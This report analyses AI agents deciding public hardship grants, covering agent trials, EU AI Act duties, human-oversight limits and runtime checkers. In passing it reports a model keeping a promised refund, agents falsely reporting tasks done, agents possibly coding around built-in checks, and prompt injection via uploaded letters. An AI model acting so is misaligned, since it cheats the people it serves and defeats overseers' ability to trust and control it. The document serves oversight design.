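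In 2026 Andon Labs opened two larger businesses managed by AI agents, a shop in San Francisco and a small café in Stockholm. Duet writes in *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority*, an article for the World Economic Forum, that the agents handled pricing, stock and suppliers and interviewed and hired staff. The shop had more than $1,000 in sales in its first four days, but Duet does not give its costs, so this figure does not show whether it made a profit. The shop's agent struggled to match prices to demand, and the café's agent ordered large quantities of supplies that did not fit the menu it had written.

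Duet describes these as failures of governance and recommends recording each agent's authority in a written profile. Such a profile would probably not have prevented the café's mistake, because the agent was allowed to order food and ordered the wrong food. A public body would also need someone to compare orders with what the kitchen, school or hospital uses.

An agent's instructions can also lead it to withhold money it owes. In a simulation, Andon Labs told Claude Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to maximise the bank balance of a vending business. *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model promised a customer a refund for an expired snack and then decided to keep the money. The customer was simulated and the instruction was unusually blunt, but governments also set savings targets. An agent that learns to save €600 by not paying a grant would be counting money that belongs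 to claimants as savings, as Robodebt did.

These trials help identify ways an agent can mishandle money. A grant applicant can forge a document as easily as a reporter can, and a supplier can plead for an exception as persistently as a customer in an office. The trials cannot be used to estimate an error rate for public spending, because each involved only one or a few businesses, the customers often enjoyed breaking the system, and the models from early 2025 are long outdated. A shop can also detect a problem from falling sales, since customers who dislike its prices go elsewhere. But a family that needs a hardship grant has nowhere else to apply, and the agency may never learn that it was wrong to refuse them.

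### Language models that decide who comes first

Several experiments have tested how language models allocate scarce goods. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the work of a real benefits office. It used confidential records of people seeking help with homelessness and asked models to judge who should have priority. The rankings varied between runs and between models, and often differed from those of the scoring systems that services already use. But when the models compared just two people, their choices broadly resembled those of members of the public.

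A model may therefore make a sensible choice between two applicants and still produce a list of 500 in which someone's place depends partly on luck. The hardship agency could make the list more stable by running each ranking many times and averaging the results, but it would still have to decide whether rent arrears should count for more than a broken boiler in January.

In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) gave models the more abstract task of dividing goods among several people. Sometimes the models could also use money to even out the result, such as by giving cash to someone who got a book when another person got a bicycle. The models often failed to use money this way, and their choices did not match what people preferred in the same situations. Some models did much better when they chose from a list of possible divisions. This suggests that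 an institution, if it uses a model at all, should work out the acceptable options itself and let the model choose among them.

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) tested 20 models in a simulation in which a model assigned work to members of a community. Most favoured high total output even when this left the members very unequal. Their choices also shifted when the researchers added social pressure to the prompt or limited the length of the answer, though a length limit should not affect an applicant's share.

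None of these experiments paid anyone real money, and newer models may be more consistent. But the instability would worry a benefits agency more than the bias towards output. The agency could try to correct the bias by instructing a model to favour those in greatest need, but it could not anticipate every change of wording that might move an applicant down the list.

### Slow caseworkers and unclaimed benefits

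People also do this work badly. Dutch officials demanded the repayments, and judges upheld the demands. Even the redress operation, which gives each parent a personal caseworker, has been slow and has made mistakes. By the end of 2025, parents and others had filed 19,903 objections to its decisions, and the authorities had dealt with 11,200. Of the objections they formally ruled on, they upheld 37% at least partly.

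Manual work also limits how many people an office can help, and many people who are entitled to benefits never apply. Automation can find these people and give them the benefits. Louisiana did this in 2010 for poor children without health insurance. Their families already received food assistance, so the state knew their incomes were low enough for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. It matched its food assistance and Medicaid records and sent the children insurance cards without asking for a new application. Families accepted the insurance by using the card.

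Louisiana enrolled about 10,000 children in the first month, according to *Louisiana Breaks New Ground* by Dorn, Hill and Adams (2012) of the Urban Institute. When the state later required parents to tick a box on the food assistance form first, monthly enrolment fell by more than half, although the children's needs and their parents' incomes had not changed.

Louisiana used the same basic technique as Robodebt, comparing one government database with another, and it used no AI agent. The main difference was that Australian families who didn't respond could end up with a debt of thousands of dollars, while families in Louisiana just had a card they didn't use. The hardship agency could let its agent search the population register and benefit records for households that probably qualify but have never applied, and then write to them. If the agent is wrong about a household, the agency will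 only have sent an unnecessary letter.

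## What must institutions that use such agents do under current rules?

A benefits agency in the EU must determine whether its agent is high-risk under the EU's AI Act before using it to search for households that qualify but have never applied. The Act distinguishes between the provider, which supplies an AI system, and the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. Most of the Act's duties concern high-risk systems, and those for benefits systems apply from 2 December 2027. Outside the EU, institutions mostly work under internal government directives and voluntary guidance.

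### Which uses the AI Act treats as high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, from biometrics to justice, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems*, an overview by Germany's network regulator. The uses that come closest to allocating, drafting and voting are:

- deciding whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and services, and granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming them
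- helping a court to research and interpret the facts and the law, and to apply the law to a case
- influencing the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one

Annex III of the EU AI Act does not mention agents that vote at shareholder meetings or in a DAO, draft legislation, or compare bids for a public contract. A ministry could therefore have AI draft a hardship law without using a high-risk system, but an agent that applies that law to a family's case would be high-risk.

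The high-risk category is broad for benefits systems. In examples published by the European Commission, a system that only recommends unemployment benefit to a caseworker is high-risk, just like one that decides, so an agency cannot avoid the rules by having a caseworker sign whatever the agent recommends. Software that flags applications for a fraud check is also high-risk, because a flag can delay the payment, and so is a chatbot that answers a caseworker's legal questions about a particular application. Software that translates applications is exempt, as is software that summarises medical reports if the caseworker still has to review the relevant information in them.

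An agent that searches for households that have never applied for benefits is a borderline case. The Commission's examples treat a system that checks eligibility before sending an invitation as high-risk, but not one that uses anonymised data to match people with suitable services. An agent that reads benefit records to find families who probably qualify looks more like the first system. There is a case for applying high-risk duties even to a tool that sends letters, because a family that the agent overlooks will never know it missed an invitation.

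These examples come from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which were out for consultation in May. They are not law, and even final guidelines do not bind the courts.

### What the grant agency would have to do

Suppose the agency buys its agent from a company that designed it to decide hardship applications, and launches it after the duties have started to apply. The company is then the provider and the agency the deployer. Under the Act's rules for deployers, which the European Commission's *Article 26* reprints, and the related provisions on rights assessments, the agency must do the following before launch:

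- check that the agent is in the EU's database of high-risk systems, register its own use, and not use an unregistered agent
- assign people with the competence, training and authority to oversee the agent, and support them
- assess how the agent could affect fundamental rights, and notify the market surveillance authority, the body that enforces the Act
- carry out a data protection impact assessment if the GDPR requires one
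- arrange to tell applicants that an AI system makes or helps to make the decision

The rights assessment under Article 27 must describe how the agency will use the agent and how often, whom the agent could harm and in what way, how people will oversee it, and what the agency will do if the harm occurs. The assessment would also be a good place to settle how the agent treats an unanswered message.

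Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to build the agent so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, stay alert to automation bias, override or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 14 does not require a person to approve each grant. An agency could read it as allowing three officials to watch 5,000 decisions a day on a screen, although Article 22 of the GDPR or national law may require more.

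While the agent is running, the agency must:

- follow the provider's instructions, monitor the agent and pass relevant information to the provider
- make sure that the data it feeds into the agent is relevant and sufficiently representative
- keep the agent's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them
- explain a decision to an affected applicant who asks

Article 12 requires these logs to record the events needed to identify risks, trace substantial changes and monitor the system. It gives a minimum list of entries for remote biometric identification but none for benefits. The agency should therefore require in the purchase contract that the log show which documents the agent read. Six months is short for a benefits dispute. An applicant who is refused in January and has her court hearing in September could find that the log no longer exists. The Act lets the agency keep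 logs for longer if the system's purpose justifies it, subject to data protection law, so it could keep each one until the time for appeals has passed.

Article 86 gives the applicant a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she believes harm her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, Article 86 also covers decisions that a caseworker genuinely made, if the agent's output was a basis for them.

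Under Article 72, the provider must also collect and analyse data on how the agent performs throughout its lifetime. The provider depends on deployers for much of this data, because only the deploying agency learns which refusals a court later overturned.

After an error, what the agency must do depends on how serious the error is:

- If it has reason to think the agent may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and promptly inform the provider or distributor and the authority.
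- If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.
- The provider must report a serious incident under Article 73, normally within 15 days of learning of it and sooner if someone has died.

Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. An agent that refuses foreign nationals more often because of their nationality would probably qualify. Wrongly refusing 50 families a day because the agent misreads one employer's payslips might not qualify, unless the refusals cause serious harm or breach such a law.

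Suspending the agent would be hard for an agency that has come to depend on it. At 15 minutes a file, its 20 caseworkers can decide 560 applications a day. Another 4,440 would go undecided each day, and after two working weeks the backlog would exceed 44,000 and include people who cannot pay for heating. The agency needs a fallback before launch, such as a small advance payment for everyone in the queue, or it will be tempted to leave a faulty agent running.

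The Act also has no general rule for reopening decisions a faulty system has already made. Whether the other families get their money depends on national administrative law and on the agency's willingness to look for them. An agency could comply with all the duties above and still correct only the cases of people who appeal, as under Robodebt.

### What applies before December 2027

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legislators justified the delay by pointing out that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

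Systems already in use by then have even longer. The Act applies to them only once their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the agency launches its agent in November 2027 instead of January 2028, it could gain more than two and a half years to comply. It would also have a reason not to update the agent, because replacing the model with one that makes fewer mistakes might count as a significant change and end the grace period.

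The European Union did not postpone Articles 72, 73 and 86 of the Act, so they have formally applied since August 2026. But they concern high-risk systems, and the EU did postpone the provision that classifies systems as high-risk. They therefore probably have little effect on benefits systems until December 2027. An applicant could still argue that Article 86 already gives her a right to an explanation because it refers directly to the uses in Annex III, and a court would have to decide.

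Some duties already apply. The Act's prohibitions, including one on certain kinds of social scoring, took effect in February 2025. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, although since the Omnibus they need not guarantee any particular level. According to the law firm COBALT, the transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, even though other duties were delayed. If the grant agent writes to an applicant about a missing payslip, the applicant must be able to tell that she is dealing with an AI system. An institution that publishes AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose this, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The GDPR and national law on delegation and discretion also apply in full.

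### An agent that outgrows its assessment

The Act classifies a system mainly by its intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies. A general office assistant that can read files, send emails and fill in forms has no single intended purpose. If a caseworker asks it to sort hardship applications by urgency, that prompt might make it a high-risk system, because the Commission's examples of high-risk systems include those intended to assess and prioritise applications for income support.

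Under Article 25, whoever changes a system's purpose in this way becomes its provider, and the law firm Taylor Wessing points out that this can include a deployer. The agency would then be responsible for risk management, technical documentation and a conformity assessment (the formal check that a system meets the Act's requirements) for a product it did not build.

The Omnibus requires the original provider to hand over documentation, describe known failure modes and give technical access. But it exempts a provider that has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Suppliers of general-purpose agents have a strong incentive to include that restriction in their terms, and an agency that ignores it may have duties it cannot fulfil. The agency would be safer keeping the assistant out of the folder that holds the applications.

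An agent can also move into a high-risk use without anyone telling it to. If a caseworker asks it to "clear the inbox", it may start by ranking applicants by need. Article 25 covers someone who modifies a system's purpose, and it is unclear whether the caseworker has done so by making that request.

Tools raise a similar problem. The Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or its purpose. If the provider connects the grant agent to a register of private debts in May, every decision from then on may draw on information that nobody tested the agent with. A careful provider would recognise this as a change, but changes are much harder to identify when an agent chooses its own tools for each case or gradually treats applicants differently because of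 notes it has saved.

Legal scholars disagree about how well the EU AI Act can handle AI agents. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, argue that it covers them in principle. Legislators deliberately left "agent" undefined because they wanted to regulate what systems do, not how developers build them. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. They also conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

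Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, think the problem lies in the Act's design, which tacitly assumes that systems have clear boundaries when they go into use, that their risks stay fairly stable, and that it is clear who is responsible for what. They also think the Act's proxies for good performance, which are accuracy, consistency and robustness, are poorly suited to agents that carry out long tasks. They want policymakers to change their approach soon.

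Which side is right depends on the agent. The grant agent performs only a few kinds of action, so its provider can fit the inventory on one page and block all other actions. An inventory for the general office assistant would have to cover most of the agency's computer systems and almost everyone it deals with. The criticism by Gardhouse and colleagues is much stronger for this assistant. They add that many agents are not high-risk and so fall outside most of the Act's duties.

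Nannini and colleagues report that by early 2026 the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. The Omnibus has since added the term "Agentic AI" to the Act, but it does not define the term and uses it only in a list of technology codes for outside certification bodies. Providers of benefits systems assess their own compliance, so the list does not affect the grant agent.

### Rules outside the EU

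In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 to US federal agencies. Under the memorandum, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, for example, people's rights or their access to government services. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train their operators, ensure human oversight and give those affected a way to appeal. They had a year to comply and must stop using systems that fall short, but an agency's own chief AI officer can grant a waiver. Judging by the Commission's examples, "principal basis" is a narrower test than the EU's. An agency could argue that a fraud flag is only one of several reasons for a refusal, whereas in the EU the same flag makes the system high-risk.

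The memorandum does not bind states and cities, although states run unemployment insurance and Medicaid, the programmes behind the failures in Michigan, Arkansas and Idaho. The Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, has written guidance for them. Cressman (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook*, gives four principles:

- define a clear purpose and measure success
- provide oversight and ownership
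- minimise known risks
- create an accessible audit trail

The playbook is for people who build agents for non-experts, such as a chatbot that helps residents apply for benefits. It presents its recommendations as goals, and teams that cannot meet all of them should write down which ones they miss and why. It is not meant for organisations that buy a general AI tool for all their staff, so it offers little help when a caseworker asks such a tool to sort applications.

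American banks have even less guidance on AI agents. In April 2026 three federal regulators issued SR 26-2, guidance on how banks should manage the risks of the models they use. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, point out that a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, but that the guidance still holds each bank responsible for governing systems it does not cover. They describe how agents in finance start by supporting decisions and gain autonomy as staff gradually relax confirmation steps, until the agents act alone under rules written for a cautious trial. A regulator could require banks to repeat their risk assessment whenever they remove such a step, but the guidance leaves this to the banks.

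Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds most federal departments and covers any technology that assists or replaces the judgement of a human decision-maker. It applies to old rule-based programs as well as to agents, so departments do not have to decide whether a system counts as an agent. They must complete a standard questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels, and publish the result. The requirements for expert review, explanations and human involvement are stricter at higher levels.

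Singapore published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It is voluntary but covers agents in more practical detail than the other texts. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access from the start, to require human approval before significant or irreversible actions, and to check regularly whether that approval still works.

| Rules | Who is bound | What triggers the duty | Can anyone enforce it? |
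|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers, public or private | A high-risk intended purpose | Yes, with fines; each member state decides how far these apply to public bodies |
| M-25-21 | US federal agencies | AI output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects | Only within government; agencies can grant themselves waivers |
| SR 26-2 | Nobody, as regards agents | Use of a model, but not of generative or agentic AI | No, though regulators can still act against unsafe banking practices |
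| Canada's directive | Most federal departments | A system makes or supports an administrative decision | Mainly within government; courts can review the decision itself |
| Singapore's framework | Nobody | An organisation chooses to follow it | No, though other laws still apply |
| Urban Institute playbook | Nobody | A team chooses to follow it | No |

For the grant agency, the biggest practical difference is between the Canadian and EU rules. Canada requires a person to make the final decision at its two highest impact levels, while Article 14 of the EU's AI Act lets the agent decide under general supervision. A wrong refusal that makes a family lose its flat is hard to reverse, so a Canadian version of the agency would probably have to return every such case to a caseworker for the final decision. But the Canadian directive sets no minimum time for reviewing a file, so 20 caseworkers with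 100 seconds for each application might still satisfy its wording.

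## Can human reviewers keep an agent within the law?

A caseworker with 100 seconds per application can satisfy a rule requiring human review without opening a single bank statement. Her review keeps the agent within the law only if she notices unlawful decisions and corrects them without wrongly changing lawful ones. Whether people can do this depends partly on their working conditions, but experiments suggest that it is difficult even for experienced professionals.

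### What a reviewer needs

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, examined these conditions in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). According to a summary by a law firm, Fox Rothschild's *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025), reviewers need the power to override the system, freedom from repercussions, relevant information and expertise. They also need time. In the benefits agency, this would mean:

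- **Information:** the reviewer sees the application, the documents and the facts the agent relied on, as well as its proposal.
- **Time:** she can open the documents and, if something is unclear, call the applicant.
- **Competence:** she knows the hardship law and the mistakes the agent tends to make.
- **Authority:** she can turn a refusal into a payment without asking a manager.
- **No penalty:** disagreeing with the agent does not count against her.

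The Dutch data protection authority published similar guidance in July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, reviewers must consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use. A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary cannot consider all of these factors.

An agency can unintentionally penalise caseworkers for disagreeing with an AI agent. If it measures them by how many files they close, a caseworker who spends 15 minutes overturning the agent's refusal of a claim falls behind a colleague who clicks "approve" to accept the refusal. Her name is also on the payment if she overturns a refusal wrongly, whereas she can say that she followed the system if she approves a wrong refusal.

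### Before, during or after the act

Requiring a person to approve each act beforehand suits acts that nobody can undo, because the agent can't proceed until the person agrees. Examples are sending an applicant's medical letter to her landlord and refusing a family's application three days before their eviction.

A person can intervene during an act only if it lasts long enough. A reviewer could step in while the agent spends a week collecting documents from an applicant, or stop a batch of payments before the bank processes it. But an agent that makes 5,000 decisions in a seven-hour day makes one every five seconds. Someone watching cannot judge individual cases at that speed and can only stop the whole agent, for example if refusals suddenly jump from a fifth of applications to a third.

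Reviewing an agent's acts afterwards suits those that the agency can easily correct, such as most payments. It can also reveal patterns that no single case shows. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), Baum, Kiener and colleagues imagine an agent that manages appointments for the head of a research group. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week it turns away a disproportionate number of students who need supervision. Someone approving the refusals one at a time might well have agreed with all of them.

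The later reviewer needs to examine what the agent did as well as what it reported. Baum and colleagues cite a live security test in which agents reported completing tasks when the system showed they had not.

### How people review machine advice

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies and found that the available research suggested people could not perform the oversight expected of them. He concluded that the policies therefore created a false sense of security and made it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms. Green last revised the paper in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so its evidence is about people working with older tools such as risk scores.

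The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested reviewers directly in an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, reported in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025).

The researchers first had 528 members of the public solve sums for five minutes and decide how much of a small loan to repay. In summer 2023, the professionals made 12 choices, each between two of these people, as if hiring or lending. They earned more if the people they chose had done well. About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest received them from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told those using the generic system that relying on it might lead them to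 discriminate.

Despite this warning, the professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women. This tendency disappeared with the fair system and reversed with the generic one, which also led to discrimination against Italians.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, reports that the professionals chose the recommended person only about 55% of the time even when the system gave that person a much better grade. Most would have earned more by always following the system. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias.

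A weak influence can still do harm if it pushes everyone in the same direction. Suppose that reviewers make 1,000 choices between an equally qualified man and woman, and would split them evenly without advice. If a system always recommends the man and the reviewers follow it 55% of the time, women get 50 fewer jobs, even though the reviewers rejected the advice 450 times. An institution that counts rejected recommendations learns how independent its reviewers are, but not whether they rejected the right ones.

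In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. A caseworker in an agency with a savings target may therefore favour refusals even if nobody tells her to. Participants also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the system, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports a University of Washington experiment in which people's choices mirrored biased advice. Participants picked three of five job candidates, four of whom had equal credentials, with simulated AI advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. They may have deferred more than the European professionals did because the equal credentials gave them little else on which to base a choice. If so, automation bias will be strongest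 in close cases, where the agent's proposal looks as reasonable as the alternatives and where a person's judgement is often most important legally.

Neither experiment resembles a full day of reviewing an agent's work, so they provide little evidence about approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from approving one routine request after another. Baum and colleagues cite older research that found that people who supervise machines become less attentive and get used to anomalies. The rarity of errors helps explain why. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each file sees 42 in a seven-hour day. If the agent gets one decision in a hundred wrong, she encounters an error about twice a week, and a colleague who approves everything without reading it will be right 99% of the time. If the agent erred only once in a thousand decisions, a reviewer would encounter an error about every five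 weeks, and staying alert would be even harder.

### Ten reviewers for 5,000 applications

Suppose checking a file properly takes ten minutes, and a reviewer who disagrees needs another five to write down reasons. Checking alone, for 5,000 applications a day, would take about 833 hours, or some 120 reviewers working seven-hour days. Green told the Financial Times that human overseers are often on a tight schedule with many cases to review, as Hindi (2025) reports for his university.

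Ten reviewers at the agency would have 70 hours a day between them. They could spend 50 seconds on each of the day's 5,000 files, or ten minutes on each of 420 files and leave 4,580 unread. If 50 of the day's decisions were wrong, a random selection of 420 files would contain about four of them, so even reviewers who caught every error in the files they read would miss about 46.

A quick look at every file would do better if it caught more than about 8% of the errors. Reviewers might catch that many when the mistakes are obvious on the page, such as a letter addressed to the wrong applicant. But they will almost never notice in 50 seconds that the agent has misread a bank statement.

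Hiring all 120 reviewers might not solve the problem either, because reviewers sometimes change decisions that were right. Suppose they correct 45 of the 50 errors but wrongly change 1% of the 4,950 correct decisions. Those changes add about 50 errors, so the agency makes slightly more mistakes than it would without reviewers.

The agency can reduce this risk by having people review only refusals. A wrong refusal usually does more harm than a wrong payment, so this review can be worthwhile even if it causes one wrong payment for every wrong refusal it corrects.

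### Setting limits before the agent acts

One response to the shortage of reviewers is to move much of the oversight to the time before the agent acts. Baum and colleagues call this anticipatory oversight. The principal writes down what the agent should pursue and within what limits, lets it work, then inspects the results and revises the instructions. People still intervene in individual cases, but on conditions that the principal has set in advance. For the grant agent, the instructions could include:

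- **Purposes:** keep people housed and their homes heated, and put this ahead of saving money.
- **Limits on authority:** pay no more than €1,000, consult only the listed registers, and never treat an unanswered message as proof of deception.
- **Considerations:** give more weight to bills due this month than to modest savings.
- **Handover conditions:** pass any proposed refusal to a person if the applicant faces eviction within 14 days.

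Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, gives another reason for deciding such matters early. Many bad outcomes occur when a system works exactly as its designers intended, so reviewing its outputs deals with effects rather than causes. In Robodebt, a reviewer who compared each debt with the department's instructions would have approved many unlawful debts, because the instructions allowed income averaging. Written limits give lawyers a chance to object before the first debt letter goes out, although officials can ignore the objection, as they did with Robodebt.

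Instructions written in advance also work poorly in unusual cases, such as that of the woman whose former partner emptied their joint account. The agency probably hasn't written a rule for her situation, and a general instruction to consider sudden losses would again leave the agent to judge what is exceptional.

A handover condition would solve this if the agent reliably recognised unusual cases. According to Fox Rothschild's *12 Myths About Automated Decision Making Systems Per the EDPS* (2025), the EDPS regards that as a false assumption because most systems cannot accurately judge their own limits. The agency could choose a condition that requires no judgement from the agent, such as passing on every proposed refusal where the applicant has attached a personal letter, which would include the woman's case. But if there were 500 such refusals a day, checking them would take 12 reviewers,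 two more than the agency has.

The agency also needs to know whether the agent follows instructions. Baum and colleagues require that the agent's behaviour change when its instructions change. To test this, the agency could rerun 1,000 old applications after telling the agent to disregard money set aside for a funeral. Some applicants with funeral savings should now qualify, while results for everyone else should stay the same apart from the agent's usual variation.

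Inspection can then reveal what the instructions left out. The agency might find that the agent refuses many seasonal workers because they seldom have a recent payslip, and tell the agent to accept other proof of income. That would help future applicants, but it would help those already refused only if the agency reopened their cases. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that current technology may not meet their requirements, in which case they want institutions to postpone high-risk uses rather than lower the standard.

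### Making the institution prove that review works

Green proposes instead that, before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could proceed only with approval. The agency could not cite ten reviewers with 50 seconds per file as a safeguard if they could not find the agent's errors.

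The EDPS moved some way in this direction with its May 2026 checklist, which calls for more formal, robust and fail-safe oversight where the risk to people is high (EDPS, 2026). The checklist is for EU institutions, so a national benefits agency would have to adopt it voluntarily. The law firm DLA Piper describes the practical task as turning legal concepts into a process that an organisation can carry out, document and improve.

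The grant agency could measure how many errors its reviewers catch by adding files with known errors to their normal workload, while making sure that no invented refusal reaches a real applicant. If the reviewers catch 18 of 20 errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. If they catch 90 of 100, the range narrows to about 83% to 94%. The agency should also count how often the reviewers change correct decisions. They must have only their normal time per file during the test, because a reviewer who performs well with ten minutes may fail with 50 seconds.

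This test can miss some errors, because an agency can plant only those it has thought of. Officials who believe savings are the right measure of need will not include the case of a family whose savings would not cover tomorrow's rent. Refusals that courts have overturned would make better test cases, because someone outside the agency identified the mistake. The test also works poorly for decisions about amounts, where several answers may be lawful.

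Testing reviewers once would not be enough, because their attention can fade after launch. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend giving decision-makers data on their own performance and biases, and monitoring the results of human and AI decisions together. This would also give reviewers the feedback that the professionals in the experiment missed.

The agency would do best to combine advance limits, which can reduce the number of cases that need a person, with tests that show how many cases each person can handle. For example, the agent could make payments by itself but need approval before refusing anyone who faces eviction or has no heating. If there were 400 such refusals a day, ten reviewers could spend ten minutes on each and still have time to write reasons for 40 disagreements. If they missed too many planted errors, the agency would have to hire more people or let the agent refuse fewer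 applicants. Refusals of other applicants would go out without human review, so the agency would have to rely on automatic checks, later samples and complaints to find mistakes.

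## How does monitoring inside a running system work?

If no person reads a decision before it takes effect, the institution has to rely on software to check it. Embedded monitoring, also called runtime monitoring, is software inside the running system that checks and records an agent's actions as they happen and can block them. Unlike the benefits agency's ten reviewers, it can examine all 5,000 applications a day. But it can only check for things that someone has turned into rules or measurements.

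### One payment from request to transfer

Suppose a man asks for €600 to pay his rent arrears, and the agent concludes from his bank statement that he qualifies. In a well-designed system, the agent can only propose the payment. A separate program, the checker, determines whether it goes ahead:

1. The agent submits a payment order with fixed fields for the application number, the amount and the bank account.
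2. The checker verifies the agent's digital signature, so that no other program can pose as the agent.
3. It looks up whether the agency currently authorises this agent to make hardship payments.
4. It compares the order with the agency's rules, such as the €1,000 limit.
5. It allows the payment, blocks it or sends it to a caseworker.
6. It records the result in the audit log, a protected record of what the agent did, on what information and under whose authority.
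7. If the checker has allowed the payment, the payment system transfers the money and the bank's confirmation goes into the log.

The checker should get its facts from the original source. To enforce the ban on second grants within twelve months, it should search the agency's own ledger, because an agent that missed a January payment would also report that there was none.

Bucci and Lu distinguish between deciding whether an act is permitted and enforcing that decision. The checker's decision has no effect if the agent can reach the payment system by another route, such as a password left over from the trial period. The payment system should therefore accept orders only from the checker. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for this kind of check, the environment where the agent runs holds neither the keys nor the rules.

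The system also has to check the agent's permissions at every request. If it checks them only when it starts up at 8 a.m., permissions that a supervisor withdraws at 10 a.m. stay in effect until the next restart. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the joint guidance of the five countries' cyber security agencies, warns that attackers can exploit such outdated permissions.

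Sometimes the checker cannot reach a verdict, for example because the population register is offline. Bucci and Lu want the system to deny the action when this happens. For a benefits agency that rule is incomplete, because a family without heating suffers if the money does not arrive. "Deny" should mean that the order waits for a caseworker, and it should never trigger a refusal letter. The same default protects applicants when the agent proposes a refusal, because the system does not send a refusal that the checker cannot verify.

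### Why the check must sit outside the agent

In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, a conceptual paper without experiments, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) explain why the agency needs more than an instruction telling the agent never to pay more than €1,000. An instruction makes a forbidden act less likely but does not prevent it if the model ignores or misreads the instruction. Checks that developers build into the agent's own program are also weak, because an agent that can write code could in principle write code that bypasses them.

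Applicants can also try to manipulate the agent. Someone might hide a sentence in an uploaded letter telling the agent to pay €5,000, and the agent might follow it. The checker never reads the letter, so the hidden sentence can't influence it, and it rejects the order for exceeding the €1,000 limit. But if the hidden sentence asks for €900, the order passes. Joshi and colleagues compare such checks to an operating system's access controls, which cannot stop someone from tricking a user into running a malicious program but do limit what the program can do.

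An outside check achieves little if the agent's permissions are too broad. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an organisation gives a procurement agent wide access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and can then change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. The log looks normal because the agent has permission to take these actions.

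The guidance recommends giving agents only the permissions they need for their task and using them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The second recommendation would seem to rule out an agent that reads bank statements and refuses hardship grants.

### From statute to rule

Some legal limits translate directly into software rules. "Up to €1,000" becomes a comparison of two numbers, and "no second grant within twelve months" becomes a search for earlier payments. "Serious need" cannot be translated this way, and a programmer who replaced it with a savings limit would be exercising the officials' discretion for them. Bucci and Lu warn that such a translation can resolve an ambiguity in a way the policy's makers did not intend, and that the software's rules can become outdated when the policy changes.

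For terms that call for judgement, the agency can write a rule about who decides. For example, the checker can verify that an authorised caseworker has signed a finding that a woman's emptied joint account is an exceptional circumstance, even though it cannot assess that itself.

Lawyers should check every rule against the provision it is meant to implement before approving it, because the checker enforces a rule even if it is unlawful, as Robodebt's income averaging was.

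### Permissions, prohibitions, duties and exemptions

Many rule systems can only allow or forbid an act. AgenticRei, a prototype that Joshi and colleagues presented in June 2026, has four kinds of rules. For the grant agency they could be:

- a permission: the agent may pay grants to eligible applicants
- a prohibition: it may not pay a second grant within twelve months
- an obligation: after a decision, it must send the applicant reasons
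- a dispensation, which is an exemption from an obligation: it need not send reasons if the applicant received the full amount

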